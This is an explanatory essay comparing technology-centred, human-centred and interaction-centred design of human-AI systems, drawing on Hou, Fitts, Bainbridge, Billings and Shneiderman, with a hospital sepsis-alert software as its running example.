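# Technology-centred, human-centred and interaction-centred design of systems that combine people and AI

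## The three paradigms and the terms used to compare them

Technology-centred, human-centred and interaction-centred design are three approaches to building systems in which people and machines do a job together. Technology-centred design starts from what the machine can do, human-centred design from the people who use it or are affected by its results, and interaction-centred design from the way person and machine exchange information, work and control.

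Suppose a hospital buys software that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that can damage the organs and kill. The software reads each patient's pulse, temperature and laboratory results and sends a warning to the ward when the risk looks high. A technology-centred team would first ask how early and accurately the software can predict sepsis, and would leave the rest of the work to the staff. A human-centred team would go to the ward and ask what a nurse with eight patients needs to see, and how many warnings an hour she can take seriously. An interaction-centred team would ask how the nurse and the software should work together on a patient's care: what information they should exchange, who may start antibiotics, and what should happen when the nurse disagrees with a warning because the patient's pulse is high from walking down the corridor.

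### Where the scheme comes from

Most of this three-part scheme comes from Ming Hou, Simon Banbury and Catherine Burns, whose *Intelligent Adaptive Systems* (2014) is a guide to designing systems that sense their users and surroundings and adjust to both. Hou is a senior scientist at Defence Research and Development Canada, where he advises the armed forces on investment in human-machine technology. Banbury runs a consultancy in human factors, the study of how people perform with equipment, and Burns is a professor of systems design engineering at the University of Waterloo. They wanted to bring together human factors and human-computer interaction, two research communities that had studied the same systems with inconsistent methods and made little use of each other's findings. Their worked examples are a control station for uninhabited aircraft and a tutoring system.

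The preface to *Intelligent Adaptive Systems* opens with an official who must decide which design approach to ask for in a request for proposals, and the designers who must respond to it. So the scheme began as advice recommending a particular approach to buyers and designers.

Hou and other colleagues set it out more fully in 2022. In *Interaction-Centred Design for Engineering A Resilient Human-AI Symbiotic Partnership*, Hou (2025) dates technology-centred design to the 1950s, human-centred design to the 1980s and interaction-centred design to the 2010s. In his slides, he calls human-centred design insufficient, problematic "or even harmful" for complex safety- or mission-critical systems. The IEEE SMC lecture abstract *Interaction-Centred Design for Responsible Human-AI Symbiotic Partnership* describes human-centred design as "obviously not sufficient" once control passes from people to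 AI, and cites the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as a warning.

The works Hou cites for that verdict include *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. Puscas's own view is much milder. She traces interaction-centred approaches to the 2010s, but adds that interaction was always part of design and that designers have not abandoned human-centred principles. She also interviewed Hou for the report, so it provides only weak independent confirmation of his scheme.

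The dates are also approximate. Puscas notes that participatory design, which brings future users into the design process, goes back to the 1970s, although one of the experts she interviewed thought that designers often made only superficial use of users' views. Human-systems integration, which treats people, technology and operating conditions as one total system, dates from the mid-1980s, and other thinking about joint systems also predates the 2010s. Technology-centred projects continued after 1980. It is therefore safer to read the decades as the time when each emphasis became prominent among designers of these systems.

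### What designers model at each stage

The scheme's technical content comes from the models that Hou and his colleagues attach to each stage. A model here is an organised description of some part of the situation. Designers use it to plan the system, and in an adaptive system the software also uses it while running.

Technology-centred design relies on a task model, which sets out the goals of the work and the steps that lead to them, with their order and timing. Mutlu's course slides, *User Modeling*, summarise it as a model of what the user is doing. For the sepsis alert, the steps might be to measure the pulse, compare it with earlier readings, estimate the risk and call a doctor. Designers go through the list in advance and automate what they can. People get the steps that the engineers did not or could not automate, which Hou and his colleagues call the leftover principle. They say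 that even at this stage designers paid attention to what users required and preferred. The task model leaves out the person's condition while doing the work.

That omission began to matter as machines took over more of the steps. People lost track of what was going on, their skills faded, and they trusted the automation too much or too little. Human-centred design therefore adds a user model, which describes what the person is doing, how, and with what knowledge. It can also cover the person's mental state, which for Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) includes workload, fatigue and stress. On the ward, a user model might record that the nurse is ten hours into her shift and has dismissed twelve of the last fifteen warnings. A designer with only the task model would have no reason to treat her differently from a colleague who has just arrived.

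Interaction-centred design widens the description in two more ways. Its system model covers the user and the machine together, including the machine's own condition, such as a loose sensor, and the effect of its advice, such as the last three warnings getting no response. Its world model covers the surroundings, including the physical conditions, the other people and objects present, and the constraints of the field. For the alert, these would include a full ward, a laboratory that closes at night and the hospital's rules on prescribing. Feigh and colleagues illustrate why surroundings matter with a satellite navigator that could show a more detailed map to someone driving slowly through a city than to the same person driving fast on an empty desert highway.

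*Interaction-Centred Design for Optimizing Human-Autonomy Symbiosis Technology* (Hou, 2021) describes three parts of the software in a military system. The first stores information about the mission's plans, timetable, tasks and environment, and tracks progress against them. The second contains models of human cognition, communication and ability to control the machine, and monitors the operator's behaviour and bodily signals. The third compares information from the first two and changes either the display or the amount of help the operator gets, and the cycle repeats. In a hospital, similar software might detect that a warning has gone unanswered while the nurse is busy with a cardiac arrest, and send it to the doctor on call.

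Adaptive automation changes its own share of the work according to the situation or the operator's state. It needs a lot of information about the operator. In 2022, Puscas described the use of bodily and neurological signals in military interfaces as still largely exploratory.

Each paradigm keeps the models used in the previous one and adds its own. An interaction-centred team still needs the task list that a technology-centred team would draw up and the picture of the user that a human-centred team would add. The move from one stage to the next therefore seems less of a break than the word "paradigm" suggests.

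### Terms for people, machines and control

A *socio-technical system* consists of people, machines, procedures and organisations that together produce the outcome. The sepsis software is only one part of such a system, which also includes the nurses, the laboratory, the prescribing rules and the managers who set staffing levels. Some people in the system never use the software. Xu and Gao (2024) warn that distorted training data can lead an AI system to disadvantage some groups, and on the ward those could be patients whose illness looks different from the cases in the records.

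*Automation* usually means a machine carrying out set functions predictably, such as an alarm that sounds whenever a temperature passes 39 degrees. *Autonomy* means the machine has more latitude and is less predictable. Software that chooses which patients to test, and changes its criteria as it receives new data, would be closer to autonomy. Puscas, who draws this distinction, says users cannot always see the difference and may face much the same problems with both. Most of the available research is on automation, and she draws lessons from it for autonomous systems.

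*Function allocation* means deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines. Puscas reports an example from studies of reconnaissance drones. Operators wanted to "fly the camera": they cared about pointing it at the right place and had little interest in steering the aircraft. Designers therefore concentrated on interfaces that removed direct control of roll, pitch and yaw, so that operators chose where to look while the machine handled the flying.

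*Authority* is the power to make a decision take effect or to stop it. *Responsibility* is being answerable for the outcome, with or without that power. For example, a doctor may have to answer for a missed infection even though a hospital committee set the risk level that triggers the alert and she cannot change it.

A person is *in the loop* when each decision requires her to act, and *on the loop* when she monitors and can intervene. If the sepsis software drafts an order for antibiotics and holds it until a doctor signs, the doctor is in the loop. If the order goes to the pharmacy unless she cancels it, she is on the loop, and her control depends on how much time she has and what she can learn in it. In 2003 a US Army Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Its operators had formal authority throughout, but Puscas writes that they had ten seconds to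 veto the computer's solution, displays that were confusing and at times wrong, and too little training for the role.

*Situation awareness* is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The standard account, which Puscas takes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, calls these, in order, perception, comprehension and projection. A nurse perceives that a patient's pulse and temperature have risen. She comprehends that this may be an infection, because he had surgery two days ago. She projects that his blood pressure could fall before the morning round. An alert that shows only a risk score might help her with perception but do little for comprehension or projection.

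*Calibrated trust* is reliance that matches how dependable the machine is in a given situation. Suppose the alert performs well on adults but nobody has tested it on children. A nurse with calibrated trust acts quickly on its warnings in the adult ward and checks them carefully in the children's ward. A nurse who acts just as quickly in the children's ward is over-trusting the alert, and one who ignores every warning after a bad week is under-trusting it.

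*Handover* is the transfer of control between person and machine during operation. Hou's example in both the 2021 talk and the 2025 slides is US Airways Flight 1549, which lost engine power about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York on 15 January 2009. The captain had to move from monitoring (on the loop) to deciding (in the loop), and had a little over 100 seconds. He landed on the Hudson River and all 155 people survived. Handovers can go wrong when the person misjudges who has control. Puscas cites research on cars that found a weak spot between partial and high automation, where crashes happen because the driver believes the car is more automated than it is at that moment.

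### The paradigms side by side

With these terms the three approaches compare roughly as follows.

| | Technology-centred | Human-centred | Interaction-centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting question | What can the machine do? | What do the people who use it or feel its effects need, and what can they manage? | How should person and machine share information, work and control in this setting? |
| Unit of design | The machine and its tasks | The person using the machine | Person, machine and surroundings as one system |
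| Holder of authority | The machine within its tasks; people for the rest | A person | Person or machine, according to the situation and agreed rules |
| Presumed source of error | Human slips and limits | Machines that fit people badly | Breakdowns between the two, such as lost awareness, misplaced trust or a failed handover |
| Main safety measure | More capable automation | Usable design, trials with users and human override | Shared information, mutual monitoring and planned handovers |

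The row on error matters most when something has gone wrong. Suppose a nurse dismissed a correct warning and the patient died. A technology-centred investigator would see a human mistake and might propose that the software order the blood test itself. A human-centred investigator would look at the screen and at the forty false warnings that came before. An interaction-centred investigator would examine the exchange between the nurse and the software, asking whether she could tell why it had raised this warning, whether it could record her reason for dismissing it, and whether anyone else would have learned of the disagreement. All three explanations could be true of the same death, and each investigator would probably find some evidence for the fault they were looking for.

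The table's entries on authority are the most approximate. Hou's position on who has the final say is closer to the human-centred column than the table makes it look. In his version of interaction-centred design, control and responsibility can pass between person and machine whenever necessary, which suggests an equal partnership. But in the 2021 talk he tells designers to believe more in the human in an emergency, because people have wisdom and ethics as well as intelligence.

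Real projects and the literature both mix the three paradigms. An earlier framework that Hou and colleagues published in 2011, *Optimizing Operator-Agent Interaction in Intelligent Adaptive Interface Design*, combines "a user-centered design approach" with software agents that adapt to the operator. Puscas lists support for the return to manual control among the requirements of human-centred interfaces for highly automated systems, although handover is supposed to be the speciality of interaction-centred design. She also cites a description of the human-centred view in which the operator is a component of the system, like its sensors or code. It would be hard to tell from a product's features alone which approach produced it.

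The labels are more useful as descriptions of what a team prioritises, which becomes clear when resources are short. If the sepsis team had three months left before launch and money for one more piece of work, it could retrain the model to catch infections an hour earlier, redesign the warning so that a tired nurse can read it at a glance, or rehearse with the night staff what happens when a nurse and the software disagree and the doctor is in theatre. Most teams would say they value all three, so the one they fund is better evidence of which paradigm they follow.

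## Technology-centred design and the work it leaves to people

Technology-centred designers use two rules to divide work between people and machines. Under the leftover principle, they automate everything they can and leave people the rest. Under the compensatory principle, they give each task to whichever does it better. The two rules can lead to different decisions about the same task. If the sepsis software could write the note that tells a family about a suspected infection, a team following the leftover principle would let it. A team following the compensatory principle would first check whether a nurse writes a better one.

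### Two rules for dividing the work

The leftover principle shows most clearly in the order of designers' questions. *Function allocation myths process and emerging methods*, a review of the literature on dividing tasks, begins with the questions of whether complete automation is mandatory (for safety reasons, for example) and whether it is achievable. Designers divide the tasks only if the answer to either is no. Whatever rule they then use, they have started from a system with no people in it. On the ward, the nurse might still walk to the bed, judge whether the patient looks ill, and call the doctor. She may be very good at these tasks, but she has them because the software could not do them.

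The compensatory principle gets its name, as the engineering blog Kitchen Soap (2013) explains, from the idea that people and machines can make up for each other's weaknesses. Its best-known form is a list of 11 statements in a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control. Paul Fitts, a pioneer of human factors, edited the report and wrote it with nine colleagues. Engineers also call the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reproduce the original, which in slightly shortened form reads:

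| People did better in 1951 | Machines did better in 1951 |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
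| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Fitts and his colleagues qualified their list by writing that nobody could foresee what machines people would build. They also recognised that cost, training and the need to maintain skills might affect whether a person or a machine should do a task. By 2011, de Winter and Dodou could cite computers that in some conditions outperformed people at chess, lip-reading and recognising faces, and machine learning as a form of inductive reasoning. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, describes language models that write, summarise, translate and produce code.

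Several entries have therefore moved, at least partly, from the human column to the machine column. A team that applies the compensatory principle consistently has to reassign the matching tasks to machines. As the human column shrinks, people keep only the tasks that machines still do worse, and the result is close to that of the leftover principle. In 1987 the psychologist James Reason described this as a paradox, in which a machine should do any task that someone can describe exactly, and human flexibility has to cover the tasks that nobody can. De Winter and Dodou reply that the list includes human abilities, such as judgement, that nobody can describe mechanically, but this reply is weaker now than it would have been in 1951.

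A fair comparison also needs data on how well both people and machines perform. Fitts and his colleagues called for research to measure this on the same tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning recount that nearly 35 years later, a reviewer complained that methods for allocating functions presumed the data on people would exist. The sepsis team would probably know its software's accuracy to a decimal place, but it might not know how many infections the nurses were catching before the software arrived.

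Fitts came to regret the list, and in 1962 he called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". A 1997 review of practitioners' opinions found that the list was still the most widely used technique for allocating functions. De Winter and Dodou defend it as a theory of what gets automated, but do not recommend it as a procedure for deciding what to automate. Engineers do tend to automate a job when a machine can do it faster, more precisely, more cheaply or with greater strength, but this is not evidence that the resulting system is safe.

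### The safety argument

Buyers can want automation for its speed or cost alone. The case that it also makes work safer runs roughly as follows:

1. People cause most accidents.
2. Machines perform tasks more consistently than people do.
3. A designer can move a task from a person to a machine without changing the rest of the work.
4. Each task that moves to a machine therefore removes a source of accidents, and more automation means more safety.

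Few designers have stated this view so bluntly, but parts of it are easy to find in the literature. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, quote Fitts on "the relative fallibility of a man to a machine". Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, writes that designers may consider operators unreliable and inefficient, and so want to eliminate them from the system.

Anyone who accepts that machines are more reliable than people has a reason to give the machine authority over its own tasks, since requiring a person to approve every action would reintroduce human error. People keep authority over the remaining tasks, which usually include taking over when the machine fails. Because operators are presumed to be the source of error, designers get little attention, even though a designer had earlier chosen every fixed rule in the software. Operators tend to remain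 responsible for failures.

Whether people cause most accidents depends on what investigators count as a cause, as with the nurse who dismissed a correct sepsis warning. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes the same pattern in aviation, industry, transport and medicine. After a failure, people with a stake in the system blame erratic individuals at the "sharp end", who do the work directly, and insist that the system otherwise worked as designed. But when designers changed pilots' equipment, the pilots' performance changed too. Bainbridge thought designers' errors could be a major source of operating problems but had no figures. People who had collected data on these errors were reluctant to publish it, because some errors are reported more readily than others and experts disagree about where an error began.

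Accident files also leave out the accidents that people prevented. Hollnagel and Dekker distinguish work-as-imagined, the job as designers and managers picture it, from work-as-done, the job as people carry it out. The two always differ, and staff close the gap by improvising. Hollnagel and Dekker even claim that no system could function without this variation in how people work. Their paper is a conceptual argument with a handful of cases. It gives good reason to think that people prevent failures as well as cause them, but it doesn't show how often they do either.

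The claim about consistency holds up better. Few dispute that a machine is more consistent than a person at a fixed, repetitive task. Its errors are consistent too, so software with a threshold set too high for elderly patients will miss the same kind of patient on every shift. The claim also fits older automation, such as thermostats, better than it fits AI, such as language models. Xu, who argues for human-centred design, says that conventional automation produces predictable output, while the output of AI systems is probabilistic and depends on context. He adds that an AI system may perform well in situations covered by its training data and poorly when the data differ.

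That leaves the assumption that a task can change hands while everything else stays the same.

### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, tested that assumption by working out what an operator's job becomes once a plant is largely automated. She wrote mainly about industrial processes, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one would expect.

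She begins with the designer who tries to get rid of the operator but still leaves the operator whatever tasks the designer could not think how to automate. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to helping the operator do them. The two kinds of task are monitoring the automatic system and taking over, or calling someone more experienced, when it goes wrong.

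Operators need practised manual skills to take over from an automated system. Studies of process operators showed that experienced ones could move a plant to a new output level smoothly, with few actions, while novices made the output swing back and forth around the target. These skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a beginner. When the output starts to swing, he cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he misjudged his last action, and correcting his mistakes adds to his workload. He also takes over only when something is already wrong, which is when the job requires more skill than usual.

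The operator also needs knowledge. People recall knowledge efficiently if they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing what happens. They forget what they are taught in a classroom unless they practise it. Bainbridge reports a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

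An operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Operators who controlled a plant by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. The knowledge they built up included readings, predictions and decisions about what they would do next. An operator who has to take over in a hurry starts without any of this knowledge.

Monitoring is harder than it looks. Bainbridge cites vigilance research from 1950 for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Some managers made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic controls can also hide a developing fault by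 compensating for it until it is beyond control.

The operator cannot verify the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the plant's owners installed it to decide faster and weigh more factors than he can. He can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the owners brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why his judgement should settle a disagreement. Bainbridge calls checking the computer "an impossible task". The job is also boring yet carries great responsibility, and it gives the operator no chance to acquire the abilities that this responsibility demands. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual.

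Perhaps the final irony, she writes, is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training operators. She proposes that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impossible. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she argues that training should teach general strategies for solving problems. She also finds it ironic that employers train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

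The paper describes a mechanism by which automation makes the person who is supposed to back it up less able to do so. It is five pages long and draws largely on other people's experiments, many of them on industrial control in the 1970s. It does not estimate how often a failed takeover leads to an accident. How often people in charge catch a machine's errors is a separate question that needs measurement.

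Fitts and his colleagues anticipated much of this in the 1951 report that contained their famous list, and they warned against using the list in the way many designers later did. De Winter and Dodou point out that the report urged "great caution" about assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over from them. Fitts and his colleagues also warned that pilots who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some of their skill in manual flying, and that an air traffic controller could not make intelligent decisions in an emergency without having followed the traffic for a short time beforehand. They recommended giving people active roles to keep them alert.

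### What else changes when a task moves

The pilot who loses his skill illustrates a more general objection. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, argue that automation transforms what people do and makes them adapt their skills and routines. If so, a designer cannot work out its effect by moving a task from one list to another. They would replace the question of what people and machines should each do with "How do we make them get along together?" In related work, Dekker adds that exploiting a computer's strength creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often ones that nobody anticipated, instead of cancelling a human weakness.

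Hollnagel and Dekker state that substitution works when the parts do not interact and do not wear appreciably. Replacing the bulb in a ceiling lamp is a fair example, since the switch works as before. People and machines working on the same job nearly always interact, because what one does determines what the other responds to next.

Their clearest case comes from a 1996 study of operating theatres by Richard Cook and David Woods. Hospitals had introduced new equipment to monitor patients whose circulation was running through a heart-lung machine. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure on the new monitors, staff had to devise a setup routine for use before every operation. Technicians plugged in the cables, labelled each channel, set the sensors to zero, assigned the channels to a window with a fixed scale and displayed that window. Staff began to call the result the "normal" screen, although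 they had to rebuild it each time. A list of tasks drawn up beforehand would have shown the equipment taking over some of the monitoring, but not the new work of setting it up.

Hollnagel and Dekker also explain part of the difficulty formally, by treating a machine as a finite automaton, a device with sets of inputs *I*, outputs *O* and internal states *S*. The current state and input determine the next state through the rule λ: *S* × *I* → *S*, and the output through the rule δ: *S* × *I* → *O*. In a joint system, some inputs come from a person. If she does something the designer wrote no rule for, the machine ignores it or falls back on a default. If the machine registers her action as a different input, it may enter a state that nobody planned for.

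Suppose the sepsis software offers two buttons, *accept* and *dismiss*. The nurse thinks a warning is probably wrong but wants to look at the patient again in twenty minutes, and neither button means that. If she presses *dismiss*, the software may give no further warning even if he gets worse. The design works only if she keeps to the responses the designer foresaw, which makes her behave like an automaton too. Software built around a language model could accept a typed explanation, which would largely solve the problem of having no suitable button, but it could still misinterpret what she typed.

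De Winter and Dodou defend function allocation on practical grounds. They grant that theories of cooperation between people and machines show designers what to consider, but object that these theories never specify whether to automate a given function and are hard to prove wrong. They cite Gavan Lintern, who argued that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously abandon the question of who does what. They also reject the charge that Fitts saw people as inferior machines, citing a warning in the foreword to his report against relying exclusively on a machine model of human behaviour.

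They have a point about design, since somebody still has to decide whether the software may order a blood test. But Dekker and Woods are right about prediction. The sepsis team cannot predict the new accident rate by subtracting the nurse's past errors from the accident total, because the change also alters her work. The simple argument from premises to safety therefore fails, though showing that automation makes work more dangerous would require separate evidence.

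### When more automation does make work safer

A small calculation shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose a plant has *N* disturbances a year, the machine handles a share *m* of them without help, and the operator handles a share *h* of the rest. If every disturbance that neither handles causes an accident, the plant has *N* × (1 − *m*) × (1 − *h*) accidents a year. The figures below are invented and set *N* at 1,000.

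| Arrangement | Machine handles | Left to the operator | Operator succeeds in | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised operators, no automation | 0% | 1,000 | 99% | 10 |
| Automation, operators as good as before | 99.5% | 5 | 99% | 0.05 |
| Automation, operators out of practice | 99.5% | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Weaker automation, operators out of practice | 98% | 20 | 40% | 12 |
| Automation, nobody to take over | 99.5% | 5 | 0% | 5 |

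The second row shows a two-hundredfold improvement, but it assumes that moving tasks from people to machines has no side effects. According to Bainbridge, *h* falls as *m* rises, because operators get less practice and only the awkward cases reach them. With ten operators and five such cases a year, each operator would handle one every two years on average. The fall in *h* reduces the improvement to fourfold in the third row, and in the fourth row the automated plant has more accidents than the manual one.

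The last row contains the best argument for technology-centred design. Practised operators fail in 1% of cases, so a machine that fails in fewer than 1% is safer than they are, even if nobody ever takes over from it. Designers who can reach that level do not need to solve the problems of monitoring and takeover, and can spend their money on the machine instead. The logic is sound, although the calculation slightly overstates the machine's advantage because it ignores any new kinds of disturbance the machine introduces.

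Bainbridge accepts that designers need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, where a failure develops within a few seconds, as in some nuclear reactors. If they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she says nobody should build the plant. She also reports an experiment in which people controlled a single simple loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a busier cockpit simulator. Partial automation can evidently be worse than either full automation or none. In another experiment, people performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added work.

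A driverless taxi belongs in the last row because no one in the car can take over in the second before a collision. But it still leaves work for people. Bainbridge quotes an earlier observation that even highly automated systems, such as power networks, need people for supervision, adjustment, maintenance, expansion and improvement. A taxi fleet also needs people to repair the cars and to deal with any that stop and cannot continue.

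Judging whether such taxis are safer than human drivers requires comparing crashes per mile, by severity, on comparable roads. Xu cites 233 reported AI incidents in 2024, 56.4% more than the year before, and notes that the cases in one public database include self-driving vehicles that killed pedestrians. These records are useful for learning how the systems fail. But the number of AI systems in use has probably grown, and people may have become more willing to report incidents. Without the miles driven, a count also cannot show whether human drivers would have killed more people or fewer.

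### Models that developers test alone

Many AI projects now follow the technology-centred approach without anyone having chosen it. Developers train a model, score it on a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases with known answers) and, if the score is high, offer it for use. Mark Sujan, a human-factors specialist, writes in the University of York's *A systems perspective of AI in healthcare* that most healthcare AI has been evaluated only retrospectively, on past cases. These tests show that the technology performs well in isolation and with high-quality data, but conditions in a hospital are messier. His piece is a commentary without trial results, but his concern applies even when the model is good.

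The same model can produce a much higher share of false alarms on the ward than in testing if the condition it detects is rarer there. Imagine that the sepsis software detects 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of patients without sepsis. The developers test it on 1,000 past records, half of them from patients with sepsis. It raises 400 correct warnings and 50 false ones, so 89% of its warnings are right. On the wards, perhaps 20 patients in 1,000 have sepsis. The software now raises 16 correct warnings and 98 false ones, so only 14% of its warnings are right and the nurse gets about six false alarms for every real one.

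The real gap could be larger, because the ward's patients may differ from those in the records and a loose sensor or late laboratory result can spoil the data the software depends on. It could be smaller if the developers tuned the threshold to the hospital's own patients before launch. Either way, the benchmark result is little guide to what happens after a warning. The patient gains nothing from an early warning if the nurse is too busy to act on it, and a false warning that she can rule out in ten seconds may do no harm. In the calculation above, the developers have estimated *m* on patients from elsewhere and have not looked at *h*.

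A benchmark also wouldn't measure the incidental benefits of the old way of working. Sujan's example is a nurse who checks an infusion pump, the device that feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. A task list would show this as a technical check that software could do, but the nurse also uses the visit to find out how the patient is really feeling, which both staff and patients consider important. Automating the check might make the pumps more accurate but remove the conversation in which a patient first mentions feeling feverish.

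## Human-centred design and the rule that people stay in charge

A human-centred team would probably have learned about the nurse's conversations at the infusion pump before automating the check, because such a team starts by watching people work. Supporters of this approach usually claim both that designers should fit systems to people's needs, abilities and limits, and that people should have the final say over what the machine does. A designer can accept either claim and reject the other, and the two claims need different arguments.

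### Fitting the system to people

BSI's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019) is the British edition of ISO 9241-210, the international standard for human-centred design, which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2025. ISO defines human-centred design as an approach to developing interactive systems that aims to make them useful and usable. Designers concentrate on the users and what they need, and apply existing knowledge of human factors and usability. The standard has six principles:

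1. Designers work from an explicit understanding of the users, their tasks and their environments.
2. Users take part throughout design and development.
3. User-centred evaluation drives and refines the design.
4. The team repeats the process as it learns more.
5. The design covers the user's whole experience.
6. The team includes people with skills and perspectives from several disciplines.

A team works through four activities, and returns to earlier ones when it learns something that changes them. The first is to understand the *context of use*. For the sepsis alert, the team might spend several shifts on the ward, including nights, and find that the nurse's phone already buzzes for call bells and infusion pumps, that she often reads it with one hand, and that she knows which patients always have a fast pulse.

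The team then turns its observations into *requirements* that it can test. One might be that a nurse can tell within ten seconds which readings set off a warning. Requirements often conflict, and the standard has a separate step for resolving the trade-offs. In the earlier calculation, the software raised 16 correct and 98 false warnings for every 1,000 patients, and missed four infections. Suppose a higher threshold would cut the false warnings to 30 but miss six infections. Nurses might prefer it because about a third of the warnings would be right instead of a seventh, but it would be worse for the two extra patients whose infections went unnoticed. ISO expects teams to identify the needs of other stakeholders as well as those of users, so the team shouldn't set the threshold on nurses' preferences alone.

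Next the team makes a *prototype*. The first version could be a drawing on card, with a third button marked "remind me in twenty minutes" next to *accept* and *dismiss*.

The last activity is *evaluation*. Nurses at the end of a night shift try the mock-up on invented patients. Perhaps half of them think a risk score of 80 means the patient is very ill, when it means that an infection is likely. The team changes the screen and tests it again. The standard also covers inspection by experts and long-term monitoring after launch, which might show that staff have started pressing the reminder button just to silence the phone.

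ISO writes that ten years of use have validated these principles. That is evidence that teams can apply them, but it doesn't measure how many accidents they prevent. The standard also doesn't cover health or safety in detail, so a hospital would need further guidance on both.

None of the six principles requires that the nurse make the final decision. A team could follow all six and still conclude that the software should order the blood test itself, because the nurses were busy and wanted it to.

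### Billings and the pilot in command

The claim about final authority comes from aviation. The US airlines' trade association had complained that the industry lacked "a scientifically based philosophy of automation" for deciding which tasks belonged to the pilot and which to the machine. Charles Billings, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, proposed one in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991).

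Aircraft automation had a good safety record at the time. Accident rates had been stable or falling for two decades. Far fewer crews flew a working aircraft into a hillside after 1975, when airliners began to carry devices that warned of approaching ground but left the pilot to pull up.

But Billings also saw a new kind of accident. In crashes at Detroit and Dallas, the warning system failed to alert the crew that the aircraft was not set up for take-off. Both crews had apparently missed the required check. Airlines had installed these warnings as a backup, but after years of dependable service crews had come to treat them as the main safeguard. Billings also expected passenger numbers to rise 75% by the end of the century. If flights grew at the same pace and the accident rate stayed constant, there would be 75% more accidents.

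His principles form a chain:

1. The pilot bears ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight, so the pilot must be in command.
2. To command effectively, the pilot must be involved.
3. To be involved, the pilot must be informed.
4. The pilot must be able to monitor the automation, which must therefore behave predictably.
5. The automation must also monitor the pilot, and each must know what the other intends to do.

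The first step, from responsibility to authority, is mainly an argument about fairness, since it seems wrong to hold someone responsible for a decision she had no power to change. But a manufacturer could instead match the two by giving the machine authority and accepting responsibility for what it does. Billings's first principle rules this out only if the pilot's responsibility is fixed.

The next three steps are harder to dispute. Anyone who puts a person in command has to give her the information and involvement she needs to exercise that command, which the Patriot operators, with their ten-second veto, did not have. Experiments have to test whether a well-informed person then catches the machine's errors.

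The two claims about human-centred design can also conflict. Billings describes new aircraft whose control systems prevented pilots from flying outside set limits. Such a system may fit people very well, because it protects a startled pilot from a mistake, but it also takes away part of her command. A designer who cares only about fit would keep the limits if they saved lives, while one who insists that the pilot have final authority would want her to be able to override them.

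Billings attributed the new accidents to the interaction between operators and automation, and his fifth principle is that each should monitor the other. Much of the central idea of interaction-centred design, which Hou dates to the 2010s, was already in this human-centred document from 1991. Billings later extended the guidelines to air traffic management in *Human-Centered Aviation Automation* (1996).

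### High automation together with high control

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, puts human control and automation on separate axes, so that a design can add automation without taking command away from people. He rejects the trade-off in the best-known scale of automation, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. Its ten levels run from full human control to full automation, so more of one always means less of the other. The table combines some of Shneiderman's examples with the four versions of a hospital pain pump that he uses to explain the two axes.

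| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Riding a bicycle or playing the piano. The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose. | Taking a picture with a phone camera. The patient squeezes a trigger, and the pump uses sensors and machine learning to choose a suitable dose. |
| **Low human control** | A mousetrap. A drip delivers a fixed amount of painkiller. | An airbag or a pacemaker. The pump sets the dose from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors. |

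Shneiderman recommends the top right of his chart, where human control and automation are both high, for complex, poorly understood tasks in changing conditions. He doesn't think every product belongs there. An airbag has to open before anyone could decide to open it, and people play the piano partly for the pleasure of doing it themselves.

A phone camera combines high human control with high automation. The photographer chooses the subject and the moment, and previews the picture on the screen. The camera sets the focus and aperture and compensates for her shaking hand. If it focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, she can touch the person's face on the screen to correct it. She controls the goal, and the camera handles most of the means. The top-right version of the sepsis alert might continuously monitor every patient's readings, let the nurse record that a fast pulse is normal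 for this man, and show her what had changed since the last warning.

The old trade-off returns when a person and a machine would set the same thing to different values at the same time. Even the trigger pump in the top left needs a lockout, typically six to ten minutes according to Shneiderman, to prevent overdoses. A patient can therefore have at most six to ten doses an hour, however often she squeezes the trigger. She may be in pain and sure that she wants another dose, but the pump will not deliver one until the lockout ends.

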